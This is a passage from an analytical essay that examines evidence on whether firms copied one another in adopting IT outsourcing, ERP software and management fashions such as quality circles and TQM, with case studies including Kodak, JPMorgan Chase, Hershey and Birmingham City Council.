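Under external influence, adoption is fastest at the start, when the most firms have yet to adopt, so the total climbs steeply and then levels off. Under imitation, adoption is slow at first because there are few firms to imitate. It is fastest at 75 adopters, half of the possible total, and then slows as fewer firms remain, so the total follows a stretched S. The mixed curve is also S-shaped here, but adoption starts faster and its rate peaks earlier, at 60 adopters.

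Loh and Venkatraman found that, over the whole period, imitation described the contracts better than external influence did. When they split the period at Kodak's announcement, this was true only after the announcement.

However, the imitation equation never outperformed the mixed equation. It could not have done so on closeness of fit alone, because the mixed equation becomes the imitation equation when p is zero and so fits any data at least as well. The test therefore does not rule out a good deal of outside influence, even after Kodak's contract.

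The equations themselves may also produce the difference between the two periods. In the example above, copying accounts for 25% of new adoptions when there are 10 adopters and 71% when there are 75, although p and q stay the same. It overtakes external influence after the 30th adopter. A researcher who divided the sequence near that point would find that copying mattered more in the second period, even without an event like Kodak's contract in between.

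Sixty contracts over 29 months is also a small sample for estimating a curve, and only 13 of those months came after Kodak's announcement. Loh and Venkatraman found contracts through publications, so they would have missed any that nobody wrote about. If Kodak's deal made journalists more interested in outsourcing, the number of reported contracts would have risen faster than the number signed.

### A longer record, and a search for larger triggers

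Hu, Saunders and Gebelt (1997), in *Diffusion of Information Systems Outsourcing*, repeated the earlier analysis with 175 firms that outsourced between January 1985 and January 1995. Their sample had almost three times as many adoptions over a period four times as long. They fitted the external-influence and internal-influence equations and two versions of the mixed-influence equation. Mixed influence described the spread best, and they found no Kodak effect, which contradicted the earlier result.

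The longer record is better evidence on whether Kodak changed the course of outsourcing, but ten years of data could easily hide a brief burst of imitation in the months after the contract. The two teams also disagree less than it seems. Hu and colleagues reject a special role for Kodak but not the idea that firms influenced one another, since their mixed result still includes a term for imitation.

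Mann and co-authors, in *Are there contagion effects in information technology and business process outsourcing?* (2011), proposed that a different kind of trigger, contracts worth more than $1 billion, set off further deals. In a doctoral dissertation, *Outsourcing of IT Services* (2012), Mann tested this idea on 80 announcements from 1999 to 2008 with known dollar amounts. Mann reasoned that if outsourcing spread without contagion, deal sizes should follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with many small values and a few very large ones. They did not, which Mann took as a sign of contagion.

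Most of the mismatch comes from the smallest deals, though. The lognormal curve predicted about three deals below $1 million, and there were 11. That gap accounts for about nine-tenths of the test statistic. Above $1 billion, where the supposed triggers are, the curve predicted 11 deals and there were eight. A surplus of small contracts could have many causes, and Mann acknowledges that the sizes may be more spread out than a lognormal curve allows.

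Mann also checked whether smaller firms made up a larger share of the deals in periods that followed very large contracts. They did, but Mann chose 76,000 employees as the cutoff between smaller and larger firms after trying other values. Choosing a cutoff after seeing the data makes a chance result more likely. This cutoff also counts companies with 70,000 employees among the small firms that are supposed to be imitating a giant company.

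Another part of the dissertation fits growth curves to spending on outsourced IT in four industries, including banking and health care, from 1999 to 2007. In most of the estimates, imitation had a stronger effect than outside influence. But Mann judged that a Weibull curve, in which growth depends only on how much time has passed, fit best. Mann still interprets the curve's early rise as a sign that some firms were ready to outsource and others soon imitated them, though the curve fits the spending very closely without any term for imitation.

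### How an S-shaped curve can arise without copying

Suppose 150 firms run their own data centers, and their annual costs follow a bell curve with an average of $10 million and a standard deviation of $2 million. Each firm outsources as soon as a supplier charges less than the firm spends. The supplier starts at $15 million and cuts its price by $1 million a year. No firm knows what the others have done.

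| Supplier's price | Firms that have outsourced | Number given by the imitation equation |
|---|---|---|
| $14 million | 3 | 5 |
| $12 million | 24 | 23 |
| $10 million | 75 | 75 |
| $8 million | 126 | 127 |
| $6 million | 147 | 145 |

The last column uses the internal influence equation with q at about 0.0057. It is never off by more than two firms, although none of these firms is imitating anyone. The S shape comes from the bell curve of costs. A few firms have very high costs and outsource early, most have costs near the average and outsource in the middle years, and a few have such low costs that they wait until the end. A researcher who had only the yearly totals could not tell whether the firms had copied each other.

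Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, explain that differences between adopters can produce such a curve, and show that a similar problem affected one of the best-known studies of copying. In that study, published as the 1966 book *Medical Innovation*, Coleman, Katz and Menzel followed 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities as they began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. Later writers often credited the study with showing that doctors took up the drug because their colleagues had.

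Van den Bulte and Lilien doubted that doctors had needed much persuasion from colleagues. Tetracycline was chemically similar to two successful antibiotics, had fewer side effects and cost patients no more. Doctors could soon see whether it was working and change the treatment if it wasn't. Lederle, the first company to sell it, budgeted for 105 mailings to every US doctor in the first year, in addition to visits from its sales representatives. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one representative recalled, using Lederle's brand name for the drug.

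The original data did not include marketing, so Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the pages of tetracycline advertising in three medical magazines, giving recent months more weight. They analyzed 121 of the doctors month by month. When they left advertising out, doctors with the most exposure to colleagues who already prescribed the drug had two to three times the odds of starting to prescribe it as doctors with no exposure. Exposure was statistically significant under all four of the ways they measured it. When they included advertising, exposure was not significant under any of the four, while Lederle's advertising was significant in every case.

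This result is stronger evidence against copying than for advertising. Each month's advertising figure was the same for every doctor, so anything else that grew over the same months could have affected the analysis similarly. Van den Bulte and Lilien also point out that their model does not separate hearing about a drug from deciding to use it, so it could miss an influence that matters mainly at the second stage. The original interviews contain signs of such an influence. Sales representatives made up 52% of the first sources of information that doctors mentioned, and colleagues 10%. Among the last sources before a doctor adopted the drug, colleagues were the most common, at 28%, and sales representatives made up 5%.

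Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, concluded that contagion was not the main force behind tetracycline's spread among doctors, while some later statistical work on the same data finds that doctors' networks did contribute. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, which examined doctors in Manhattan, found that contagion affected individual decisions even after controlling for marketing, which also had an effect. It estimated that contagion amplified the effect of marketing by about 11%. On this evidence, professionals do copy one another, but much less than the raw adoption curves suggest.

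### What this means for the Kodak effect

Like Lederle with its mailings, outsourcing suppliers were promoting their product, and consultants were promising large savings. After July 1989, IBM could mention Kodak to every potential customer, and each new client gave it another example to cite. If IBM's sales effort grew with its client list, the resulting contracts would appear as imitation in the equations, which have no separate term for marketing.

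A forecast like the Yankee Group's is even harder to classify. It comes from outside the group of adopters, which would make it an external influence, but it persuades executives by predicting what their peers will do. Any firms that acted on it were responding to imitation pressure, even if no contract they knew of had impressed them.

Some firms also had their own reasons to outsource. Smith, Mitra and Narasimhan (1998), in *Information Systems Outsourcing*, tested explanations such as the need to cut costs or raise cash by comparing firms that signed large contracts against others in their industries. They found significant financial differences between the two groups around the time of outsourcing. Copying could still have played a part, since a firm short of cash may get the idea of outsourcing from Kodak. But a model in which all the remaining firms are equally likely to sign leaves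 out important financial differences between them.

A better test would compare firms at the same date, some with close ties to earlier adopters and some without. Van den Bulte and Lilien's data allowed this comparison for doctors. Within any one month, doctors with more exposure to colleagues who had adopted were not significantly more likely to adopt. A national count of outsourcing contracts doesn't allow this comparison, because at any given date it is the same for every firm.

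The Kodak effect is therefore possible but poorly supported. Loh and Venkatraman's result depends on a short period and a small sample, and it disappears in the longer record. Even a curve that proved imitation would not show whether firms were learning from Kodak, trying to look as modern as Kodak (DiMaggio and Powell's mimetic isomorphism), or worrying about a competitor's costs.

### JPMorgan Chase takes its computers back

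Some outsourcing customers later renegotiated their contracts, and others canceled them and brought the work back in-house, which the industry calls backsourcing. JPMorgan Chase backsourced less than two years into a seven-year, $5 billion contract with IBM, signed at the end of December 2002. The contract covered data centers, help desks and networks, and about 4,000 employees and contractors were to move to IBM. According to Global Custodian, the bank kept software development and desktop support.

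JPMorgan Chase's contract with IBM looks at first sight like a case of copying. Berkowitz's *J.P. Morgan, IBM in a $5 b, 7-year contract* described it as a cost-cutting move that mirrored those of other banks. Deutsche Bank had signed a $2.5 billion contract with IBM earlier the same month, according to CRN's *IBM Wins $5 Billion, Seven-Year Outsourcing Deal With JPMorgan Chase*.

JPMorgan could not have been reacting to Deutsche Bank's contract. eWeek's *Consolidation Move Sealed $5B IBM Deal* (2003) reported that JPMorgan had originally planned to divide the work among several suppliers, and decided in the summer of 2002 to look for a single one. It was choosing between IBM and Electronic Data Systems months before Deutsche Bank signed. Both banks may have been following an industry trend, or they may have had similar costs to cut. The order of the announcements reveals little about either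 possibility, because large contracts take a long time to negotiate.

IBM took over the operations in April 2003, according to the Irish Examiner. In July 2004 JPMorgan completed its merger with Bank One. On September 15 JPMorgan Chase (2004) announced that it would take back the work, along with the 4,000 people, from January 2005. Its stated reason was that the merged firm had enough scale and skill to run its own infrastructure.

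The merger had also brought in executives who preferred to bring IT work in-house. Jamie Dimon, the new president and chief operating officer, had canceled a $2 billion contract with IBM and AT&T in 2002 while running Bank One (McDougall, 2004, *Chase Cancels IBM Outsourcing Deal, True To Its President's Form*). Austin Adams, the new chief information officer, also came from Bank One. Gibson (2004), in *JPMorgan Reclaims IT*, writes that Adams had taken IT work back from suppliers six times at earlier employers.

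Adams's main argument was that outsourcing weakened accountability. He told Gibson that people in any company blame each other when something goes wrong, but that he found this far worse when a supplier was involved. He thought smaller companies were more likely to benefit from outsourcing, because a firm has to be large to attract good technical staff and bargain with vendors. If he was right, a small firm that followed JPMorgan in bringing IT back in-house could make as bad a mistake as one that had copied its outsourcing contract.

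Adams later told the trade magazine Baseline that the bank wanted to use the three data centers in which Bank One had invested more than $500 million. It had also stopped paying IBM's margins of 15% to 20% on hardware and software. He said it was too early to estimate the total savings, and the bank said only that its operations were as efficient as they had been under IBM.

CIO's *Backsourcing Pain* called JPMorgan Chase's two changes of course a cautionary tale, said they had hurt productivity and morale, and noted that companies usually pay more in the short term when they take IT back. The consultancy Strassmann thought the bank had cancelled its IBM deal because it had been massively overspending on technology, according to Finextra's *JPMorgan Chase's excessive tech spending killed IBM outsourcing deal*.

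JPMorgan's cancellation is weak evidence that the original contract was premature. The bank could not have known in December 2002 that it would merge with Bank One a year and a half later, but it knew that a merger or a change of executives was possible during a seven-year contract. This was a reason to negotiate a way out, though not necessarily a reason to avoid signing.

JPMorgan got out fairly easily because the people who knew the systems were still there. Baseline reports that the bank recovered nearly all of the 4,000 workers. If IBM had spread them among its other clients, JPMorgan would have regained its data centers without the staff who understood them.

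### Why firms took work back

Explanations of backsourcing fall into two groups. In one, outsourcing disappointed the customer, usually because it cost more than expected or the service was poor. In the other, the customer changed through a merger, a new owner or new executives with different ideas about technology. JPMorgan's own account belongs to the second group, as does the case of Asda, a British supermarket chain. According to Tech Monitor, Asda's outsourcing project with IBM ended when Walmart became its owner in 1999.

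Counting reversals can overstate how many firms adopted too early, because contracts end for different reasons. A contract that fails because the supplier was never able to do the work suggests that the customer should have checked more carefully, but one that ends because the customer doubled in size does not. JPMorgan could attribute its reversal to a merger, whereas Klarna and Commonwealth Bank had no such explanation when they reversed decisions to replace customer service staff with AI.

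Firms have an interest in presenting a mistake as a change of strategy, which is less embarrassing to announce. In its press release, JPMorgan praised IBM and promised to keep working with it. Outsiders therefore learn little from such statements about how well the service worked.

A reversal can also be limited in scope. Adams objected to giving up control of the bank's technology but not to moving jobs. CIO Insight's *Prominent “Opponent” of Offshoring, Isn’t* reported that he expected to have about 3,000 offshore employees in India by the end of 2005, doing call center, accounting and other work.

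Outsourcing continued even as some firms brought work back in-house. SCL's *Insourcing* (2005), published by a British society for technology law, described a gradual but significant rise in insourcing at a time when the move toward outsourcing seemed unstoppable. Mann cites industry figures showing that North America had 20% more outsourcing transactions in 2010 than in 2009, as well as research by Han and colleagues, who found that IT outsourcing had contributed to output and productivity in US industries. If firms did copy one another in outsourcing, many of them still adopted a useful practice.

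The slow correction does not settle whether copying caused the original rush. The cascade model predicts that a little bad news can quickly stop new firms from adopting, but it is less informative about firms that have already signed. A company that has transferred its staff and sold its data centers cannot leave as soon as it changes its mind, so outsourcing would have declined slowly even if most customers had come to regret their contracts.

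## The rush to enterprise resource planning software

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which large companies bought in growing numbers in the later 1990s, required them to change how many of their employees worked. Outsourcing computers earlier in the decade had not required this. An ERP system runs a firm's accounts, purchasing, stock, production, sales and payroll from one shared set of records. Most firms had previously used separate programs for these jobs, and clerks often retyped figures from one into another.

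Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, describe how a single order entered by a salesperson may immediately change the production plan, stock levels and staff schedules, produce an invoice, check the customer's credit and order materials from suppliers. Mistakes spread the same way. If a clerk types 1,000 cases instead of 100, a standalone sales program leaves the sales department with a wrong figure, but with an ERP system the factory may have bought the ingredients before anyone notices.

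Departments that share records also have to agree on what the records mean. The sales team may count a sale when the customer orders, while the accountants count it when the truck leaves. Both teams can keep their own rule if they use separate programs, but a shared program needs a single rule. The firm must either change how some of its people work or pay programmers to change the software. The chief executive of Allied Waste, which abandoned its SAP system, complained that the vendor expected customers to "change your business to go with the way the software works".

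This work accounts for most of the expense. According to figures that Hitt and colleagues collected, a typical installation cost about $15 million, of which 16% went to the software license and 60% to consulting. Installation took 21 months on average, and benefits began to appear after 31 months. As with Kodak's outsourcing contract, a firm that wanted to see how ERP had worked out for a competitor therefore had to wait, in this case about two and a half years.

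### Why so many firms bought it at once

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. A firm could pay programmers to repair the old code, or it could replace the programs with an ERP system that handled the date correctly.

This could make ERP worth buying even for a firm that ignored its peers. Suppose an ERP system costs $15 million and would bring $12 million in benefits, so the firm should not buy it. But if keeping the old programs means spending $5 million on repairs, buying ERP avoids that expense and leaves the firm $2 million better off. Every firm with old programs faced the same deadline, so many would have bought ERP in the same few years without any copying.

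The deadline also explains some of the haste. At the average pace of 21 months, a firm had to start by the end of March 1998 to finish before 2000. A firm that started later had to work faster than average, do less, or repair the old programs as well, and it could not postpone the deadline to allow more testing.

The date problem cannot explain all of the adoption, because the market kept growing after the problem had passed. License and maintenance revenue was $17.2 billion in 1998, and the market was worth about $25 billion in 2004. Some of this growth came from existing customers paying for maintenance and extra users, so it overstates the number of new adopters.

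Consultants had a financial interest in ERP, since they earned far more from a typical project than the software vendor did. They had spent the early 1990s urging companies to redesign their own procedures, a practice called reengineering. They then advised companies to stop trying to invent their own processes and instead buy them ready-made from vendors such as SAP and Oracle, according to a passage from Simon Head's *The New Ruthless Economy* quoted in *technological drivers of institutional isomorphism* (Carrigan, 2015).

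Vendors also used their customer lists as a selling point, as IBM could with Kodak. In a 1996 presentation, SAP executives reported that six of the ten largest American companies used the firm's R/3 system, along with seven of the ten most profitable and nine of the ten with the highest market value. These figures don't measure what the software did for the companies that bought it. A company already among the most profitable in the country could afford a $15 million project and may have owed none of its profits to ERP.

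Firms may also have bought ERP because a powerful customer or parent company wanted them to. A small supplier that depends on one manufacturer has little choice if the manufacturer insists on exchanging orders and invoices electronically. Sharma and Daniel, in *Isomorphic factors in the adoption of ERP by Indian medium-sized firms*, interviewed staff at nine firms and found that coercive, normative and mimetic pressures, each made up of several smaller ones, contributed to adoption alongside technical and economic reasons. But all nine firms had adopted ERP, so the study cannot show whether firms that did not adopt it felt less pressure.

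The reasons for buying also changed as the software spread. Van Fenema and van Baalen (2005), in *Strategies for Dealing with Drift during Implementation of ERP Systems*, cite research in which strategic considerations mattered most early on and practical questions of installation mattered more later, a shift that a survey taken at one time would miss.

Copying probably contributed to the ERP wave, but none of this evidence shows how much.

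### How the software makes its users alike

Firms that buy the same ERP package can become more alike even if they don't want to. Benders, Batenburg and van der Blonk (2006), in *Sticking to standards*, call this technical isomorphism and add it to DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures. The package contains blueprints for central control and standard working procedures, which a firm adopts by using it. Benders and colleagues studied a Dutch publisher that wanted to differ from its competitors but adapted its organization to the system. Coercive pressure also contributed, so the case does not isolate the software's effect.

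*Technical isomorphism at work* (Batenburg, Benders and van der Blonk, 2008), by the same researchers, follows the process in more detail at a Dutch gas-transport company it calls ServiceCo. The company had a rule known internally as "SAP unless". When it needed new software, its IT department looked elsewhere only if SAP didn't offer it. If the standard package didn't fit a procedure, the company normally changed the procedure.

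ServiceCo also set up an in-house SAP support center, which saved it from hiring expensive outside specialists and earned it lower rates from SAP. To keep its certificate, the center had to limit its requests for changes to the standard software. The center's employees specialized in SAP, so they had a personal interest in the company using more of it. Each decision made sense by itself, but together they made it hard for ServiceCo to refuse the standard way of working. One employee described surrendering to an ERP supplier as self-destructive.

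SAP built its blueprints from earlier projects that it considered successful. A firm that installs them therefore copies other companies indirectly, without needing to know which ones. Unlike a firm that copies a competitor's announcement, it gets standard roles and authorizations along with the visible features, so the imitation can bring some controls with it.

But employees may not follow the controls. Batenburg and colleagues cite Le Loarne's study of a purchasing department at Pechiney, a French metals company, where SAP made staff enter certain data before they could go on to the next step. More than 70% of users said the system had significantly formalized their tasks. Some got around its checks by logging in as colleagues, or even as their bosses, which left the company with records that named the wrong person. Staff had kept their old habits despite the controls, which is what Meyer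 and Rowan call decoupling.

### Hershey misses Halloween

In 1996, the chocolate maker Hershey approved a $112 million project to replace its old systems. The project combined SAP's ERP software with programs from Siebel for dealing with customers and from Manugistics for planning supplies. A project of this size would normally have taken about four years, but Hershey allowed 30 months, partly because it wanted the new systems running before 2000.

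Hershey planned to finish installing its enterprise resource planning software in April 1999, when candy orders are relatively low. The work ran three months late, so Hershey switched over in July, as retailers were beginning to order for Halloween and Christmas. It also turned on several large parts of the system at once, an approach known as a big bang. When orders stalled, staff had to search for the fault in three vendors' products, the connections between them and their own unfamiliar procedures during the busiest months of the year.

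Hershey had plenty of candy in its warehouses but could not get it to shops on time. One reported reason was that employees had long stored extra stock in places they knew about but had not entered in the new system. An experienced worker could find a missing pallet under the old arrangement, but the new software could only assign stock that was in its records.

Hershey failed to deliver about $100 million of orders. Its third-quarter sales fell about 12% from a year earlier, and its profit fell 19%. Hitt and colleagues report that the company missed its expected earnings by 10%, and that its officials partly blamed the late installation of the software. Their explanation is believable because orders went unfilled while warehouses were full, even though executives have a reason to blame software for a bad quarter.

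Hershey could have foreseen much of this danger, because it knew by spring that the project was late and knew when retailers place their Halloween orders. Waiting until after Christmas would have avoided the busy season but left almost no time before the year-2000 deadline. Because of the choices it made in 1996, Hershey no longer had its safest option by 1999. It may have picked SAP partly because other food companies used it, but the deadline and the delay are enough to explain the disastrous timing.

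### FoxMeyer's bankruptcy and the dispute over its cause

FoxMeyer, an American drug wholesaler, planned to spend $65 million on its SAP installation and went bankrupt in 1996. Its lawyers then sued SAP and Andersen Consulting, which had helped install the system, and both denied responsibility. FoxMeyer also had thin profit margins, had lost a major customer and was struggling with a separate project to automate a warehouse. According to Hitt and colleagues, even FoxMeyer claimed only that SAP was one of the reasons for the bankruptcy. They describe it as a $7 billion company, and the planned budget was less than 1% of that, so any serious damage probably came from disrupted orders and not from the price of the software. The case is much better evidence that a troubled firm took on a risky project than that ERP can bankrupt a healthy one.

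Geneva Steel is another case where the order of events is misleading. It declared bankruptcy the day after its $8 million SAP system went live, which is too soon for bad software to have ruined the company.

### Birmingham's Oracle system

Birmingham City Council, one of Europe's largest local authorities, had used SAP since 1999 and modified it heavily to suit its procedures. After SAP said it would stop supporting this older version, the council announced in July 2019 that it would move to Oracle Fusion, an ERP system that runs on Oracle's computers. According to Computer Weekly's *Auditor*, the council acted on advice from the consultancy Socitm Advisory and expected to save £10.9 million over nine years. Other organizations had started ERP projects for similar reasons in the 1990s, prompted by the year-2000 problem and consultants.

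The council planned to "adopt, not adapt", meaning that staff would change their procedures to fit the software. Many organizations had drawn this lesson from that decade. But the council then had the software customized, and one custom-built tool, meant to match the council's books against its bank statements, did not work.

The system went live in April 2022, a year late. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) reports that officials had received a "red" warning of late payments, failed debt collection and wrong accounts. The council had frozen the design only two weeks earlier. Mark Stocks of Grant Thornton, the council's external auditor, told councillors that nobody had tested four core parts of the system: the main ledger, bills to pay, money owed to the council, and bank reconciliation. The evidence available that day showed that the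 launch was premature.

After the launch, the council could not produce accounts that an auditor could check. It misallocated about £2 billion of transactions, and for more than 18 months it had no fraud audit trail, the record of who changed what. It lacked this safeguard while its staff were correcting thousands of payments by hand.

Stocks blamed the decision to go live on "optimism bias", Computer Weekly reported. Grant Thornton also found a culture in which staff felt bad news was unwelcome or were uncomfortable passing it on. The suppliers approved the launch too, according to The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon*, and the council lacked the expertise to check their work. Novaknown cites an account of the auditor's report in which supplier staff wanted to avoid another delay and protect their reputations. Managers may launch a system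 too early because they fear being blamed for a delay, even if they are not copying anyone.

By November 2026 the two attempts to install the system had cost £128.1 million, against a 2019 budget of £19.965 million. The rebuilt system went live in August 2026 after a further delay (Brock, 2026, *Councillor slams ‘lack of respect’ over delay*). The program's director found no fault serious enough to stop the system working. In January 2026 the council forecast that the total cost would reach £144.4 million by 2027/28. The rebuild leaves out schools, which the original budget covered.

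Accounts disagree on how far Oracle was to blame for the council's effective bankruptcy in 2023. Grant Thornton called the failed system a contributory factor, not a fundamental one. Audit Reform Lab (2024), a group at the University of Sheffield, considers Oracle a more likely explanation than the equal pay claims that the council had emphasized. Three trade unions helped commission the group's report, which put the full damage at £216.5 million by April 2026. That figure is not comparable with the £128.1 million because it includes lost savings and weaker tax collection as well as project spending.

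### Whether ERP paid off

Well-known failures are a poor guide to the average result, because journalists have no crisis to report when a company's software works. Hitt and colleagues used SAP's sales records to identify about 350 publicly traded American firms that adopted its software between 1986 and 1998, and compared them with other public firms, controlling for industry, year and size. Their data contain 24,037 observations, each covering one firm in one year, including 4,069 from adopters.

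Adopters did better on most measures. They earned about 14% more before tax for the same assets and produced 4.2% more value for the same capital and labor. Investors valued them about 13% more highly relative to their assets. But these gaps shrink among large firms once the comparison accounts for how many computers each firm had. The productivity gap falls to 2.7%, and so does the gap in market value. Much of ERP users' apparent advantage therefore came from being firms that used more technology, or from other differences between the two samples.

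Comparing each adopter with itself over time gives a less flattering picture.

| Measure, adopters only | During installation, compared with before | After installation, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Value added, for the same capital and labor | +3.6% | −1.1% |
| Output, for the same capital, labor and materials | +2.4% | +0.7% |
| Stock market value, for the same assets | +6.3% | +7.9% |

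None of the productivity changes is large enough to rule out chance. The gains during installation are also surprising, since firms are then paying consultants and retraining staff. Hitt and colleagues suggest that some parts of the system were already working, or that firms were reducing inventory and the number of suppliers at the same time. If the second explanation is right, firms might have gained as much from those reductions without the software.

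The rise in market value is better supported but harder to interpret. Investors may have correctly expected gains that would take years to appear. They may also have approved of ERP because well-run companies were supposed to have it, in which case the 7.9% measures the legitimacy that ERP gave a company. The data end in 1998, too soon after most installations to show which explanation is right. A firm that went bankrupt, as FoxMeyer did, would also add no poor results to the data after its bankruptcy.

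Installing more SAP modules did not always help. Firms that installed only the manufacturing, finance and technical modules were no more productive than firms without SAP. Firms that added the human resources module produced about 8% more value than non-adopters. Adding project management as well brought no further gain, and the market valued firms with the full set less highly. A firm that bought every module to copy a successful competitor could easily have bought too many.

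SAP's American subsidiary supplied the data for this study, and one of the three researchers was his university's liaison with SAP. The limits of the data may matter more than these ties to SAP. Hitt and colleagues could not identify firms that used other vendors' ERP software, so they counted some of them as non-adopters, which would tend to hide any real benefit of ERP. They also could not rule out that prosperous firms were more likely to buy ERP.

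Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman (2007) studied 186 announcements of ERP installations and followed the firms' profits and share prices. They found some improvement in profitability but none in stock returns, so someone who bought shares in a typical adopter should not have expected to beat the market. ERP may still have created value, since investors may have raised the share price before the measurement began.

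The profit gains were stronger among early adopters. This could be because the first firms bought ERP because it suited them and later ones bought it because others had, or because ERP gave a firm an advantage only until its competitors had it too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how well the software suited each firm at the start. They face the same difficulty with early and late adopters of quality programs.

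In *The Impact of ERP-Systems on Firm and Business Process Performance*, Wieder, Matolcsy and Ossimitz surveyed adopters and non-adopters to challenge vendors' claims, and they emphasize the benefits of combining ERP with supply chain management software. Overall, the research supports a modest average benefit, with large differences between firms. It does not support the idea that ERP was an empty fashion, or that buying it was enough to make a company more profitable.

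### How companies changed their approach

After the failures of the 1990s, more companies introduced ERP in stages. Suppose a company has ten warehouses that each ship $2 million of goods a week, and a fault in the new system stops shipments for three weeks. If all ten switch on the same day, the fault delays $60 million of orders. If one switches first, it delays $6 million, and the other nine can wait until the fault is fixed.

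If the company switches in stages, it must run two systems for months and keep their records consistent. A trial at one warehouse can also miss faults that appear only when all ten use the system at once. Testing with a full day's orders before the first switch reduces that risk, and switching in a quiet season gives staff time to recover. These precautions require little knowledge of software, which makes Hershey's July switch harder to excuse.

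Companies also became warier of customization. A firm must retest every change it has made to a standard package when the vendor releases a new version, and SAP gave ServiceCo no support for problems caused by changes that ServiceCo had not reported. Standard software is cheaper to maintain, but it can be a poor fit. One of ServiceCo's own consultants warned that the company was almost taking for granted that SAP's package for utilities would meet its needs. A sensible firm keeps the few procedures that set it apart from competitors and accepts the standard for the rest. Deciding which procedures to keep takes the kind of attention that Swanson and Ramiller call mindful.

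The third change, tighter project control, was the hardest to get right. Managers set firmer budgets, named who could approve a launch and required test results first. But van Fenema and van Baalen argue that no one can plan for everything in a project this large, and that managers who try to eliminate every surprise may lose control in other ways. They recommend keeping the main objectives fixed while staff find and fix the causes of each unexpected problem. In a company with many sites, staff should then pass on what they learned to the sites that have not yet switched, so that those sites copy the earlier ones knowing what went wrong.

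These reforms help explain why companies kept using ERP software after its failures, although they did not make ERP projects safe, as Birmingham found two decades later. Most of the famous disasters came from a badly handled switch to the new system, and a company could repair the system without giving up ERP. Hershey kept SAP and upgraded it in 2002 without another disruption. Going back to separate programs that clerks had to reconcile by hand was no more attractive than before.

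Leaving was expensive, as it was with outsourcing, because replacing an ERP system means another project of the same size, with the same chance of a failed launch. Birmingham stayed with Oracle even after deciding to start again. The long life of ERP is therefore no evidence that firms were right to install it so quickly.

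## What companies gained and lost by following management fashions

Companies kept using ERP software after the rush to buy it ended, but they dropped many management techniques of the same era. In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson (1996) describes a management fashion as a passing collective belief that some technique is at the forefront of progress. The consultants and other trendsetters who spread these beliefs compete to be first with the next one. Managers pay attention partly because they have real problems to solve, and partly because investors and others expect them to keep improving. Once every company has used a technique for ten years, it no longer looks like an improvement, however well it works. A company may therefore drop a technique because it failed, or only because it is old.

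### The rise and collapse of quality circles

A quality circle is a group of workers who meet to discuss how to improve the quality of what they make. Japanese manufacturers used them, and in the early 1980s American companies followed. In a New York Stock Exchange survey, nearly a third of US organizations with more than 500 employees reported adopting circles between 1980 and 1982. Another estimate put the share among Fortune 500 companies at 90%. A later survey found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted circles had dropped them by 1987.

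Together, the last two figures mean that about 450 of the 500 companies tried quality circles and fewer than 90 still had them a few years later. But the figures come from different surveys and don't show how many workers at each company took part.

Abrahamson also found that the number of articles about quality circles grew rapidly in the early 1980s, peaked in 1983 and was back to its old level by 1986. Many companies had adopted circles before the publicity peaked, so the press was reporting the trend as well as encouraging it. A technique's loss of popularity does not show that managers had settled whether it works. The number of articles about employee stock ownership, for example, rose and fell three times between 1914 and 1986.

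In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999) examined the amount and content of writing about quality circles. While the fashion was growing, the writing was emotional, enthusiastic and poorly reasoned. One argument from 1981 was that Japan's supremacy in manufacturing proved that circles had worked there, which ignores everything else Japanese factories did differently. Careful, qualified writing became typical only as the fashion declined. Abrahamson and Fairchild call this pattern "superstitious collective learning". By the time managers could easily find a sober assessment, most had already adopted quality circles, and many were giving them up.

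They also found that different groups started and stopped promoting quality circles at different times, and that the events that triggered the fashion were specific to that period. The few years that quality circles lasted are therefore a poor guide to how long another fashion will last.

### More admired, but no more profitable

A company can benefit from a fashionable technique that does not raise its profits. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) studied 100 of the largest US industrial corporations in the early 1990s, when quality programs, self-managing teams and employee empowerment were popular. It counted the magazine and major newspaper articles that mentioned each company together with one of these techniques. One measure adjusted this count for the company's size. The other divided it by the total number of articles about the company, which made the measure harder for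 a publicity department to inflate.

Press mentions do not show whether a company used a technique, so Staw and Epstein also needed a list of companies that did. They took it from Easton and Jarrell's study of total quality management (TQM), a set of methods for reducing errors throughout a business, such as statistical checks on production and teams that look for improvements. Easton and Jarrell searched annual reports, directories and award lists, and approached 207 companies that seemed to have TQM. Fourteen declined to take part, and 17 turned out to have no TQM system. Easton, a former senior examiner for a national quality award, judged the efforts of another 53 inadequate after interviewing a manager at each.

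Of the companies that appeared from outside to practice TQM, 36% were not seriously doing so. Meyer and Rowan had predicted such decoupling but had not measured it. The figure is rough, covers only one technique, and depends heavily on one examiner's judgment, but it suggests that a company's public statements are a poor guide to its daily work.

The list of serious users included 36 of the 100 corporations. Neither these companies nor those with the most press coverage became significantly more profitable than the rest over three to five years. Over one year, companies whose coverage focused more on the fashionable techniques were slightly less profitable.

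Companies that adopted popular management techniques did improve their reputations. Each year, *Fortune* magazine asks executives, outside directors and financial analysts to rate companies in industries they know. In 1995 the average score was 6.67, and most companies were within a point of it. Between 1991 and 1995, companies with total quality management (TQM) gained about 0.35 points relative to the others, after allowing for size and profitability. Press coverage had a separate effect, and among companies that used TQM, those with more coverage for popular techniques tended to gain more.

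Staw and Epstein took account of each company's earlier reputation, so their result can't be explained by companies that had always been admired attracting more coverage. They also argue that if journalists favored winners, journalists would have written about these techniques mainly at profitable companies, which they did not. This argument is good for profits but weaker for other kinds of prestige. For example, a new chief executive might impress journalists in 1991 and the rest of the business world by 1995, in which case the coverage would come before the admiration without causing it.

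The choice of statistical tests also made an effect on reputation easier to find. Staw and Epstein used two-tailed tests for profitability, which detect a change in either direction, but one-tailed tests for changes in reputation, which require less evidence if the change is in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, the share of a company's coverage devoted to fashionable techniques would still predict its reputation three years later, but not four or five. The results for the amount of coverage and for TQM hold under either test.

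### Did the techniques fail?

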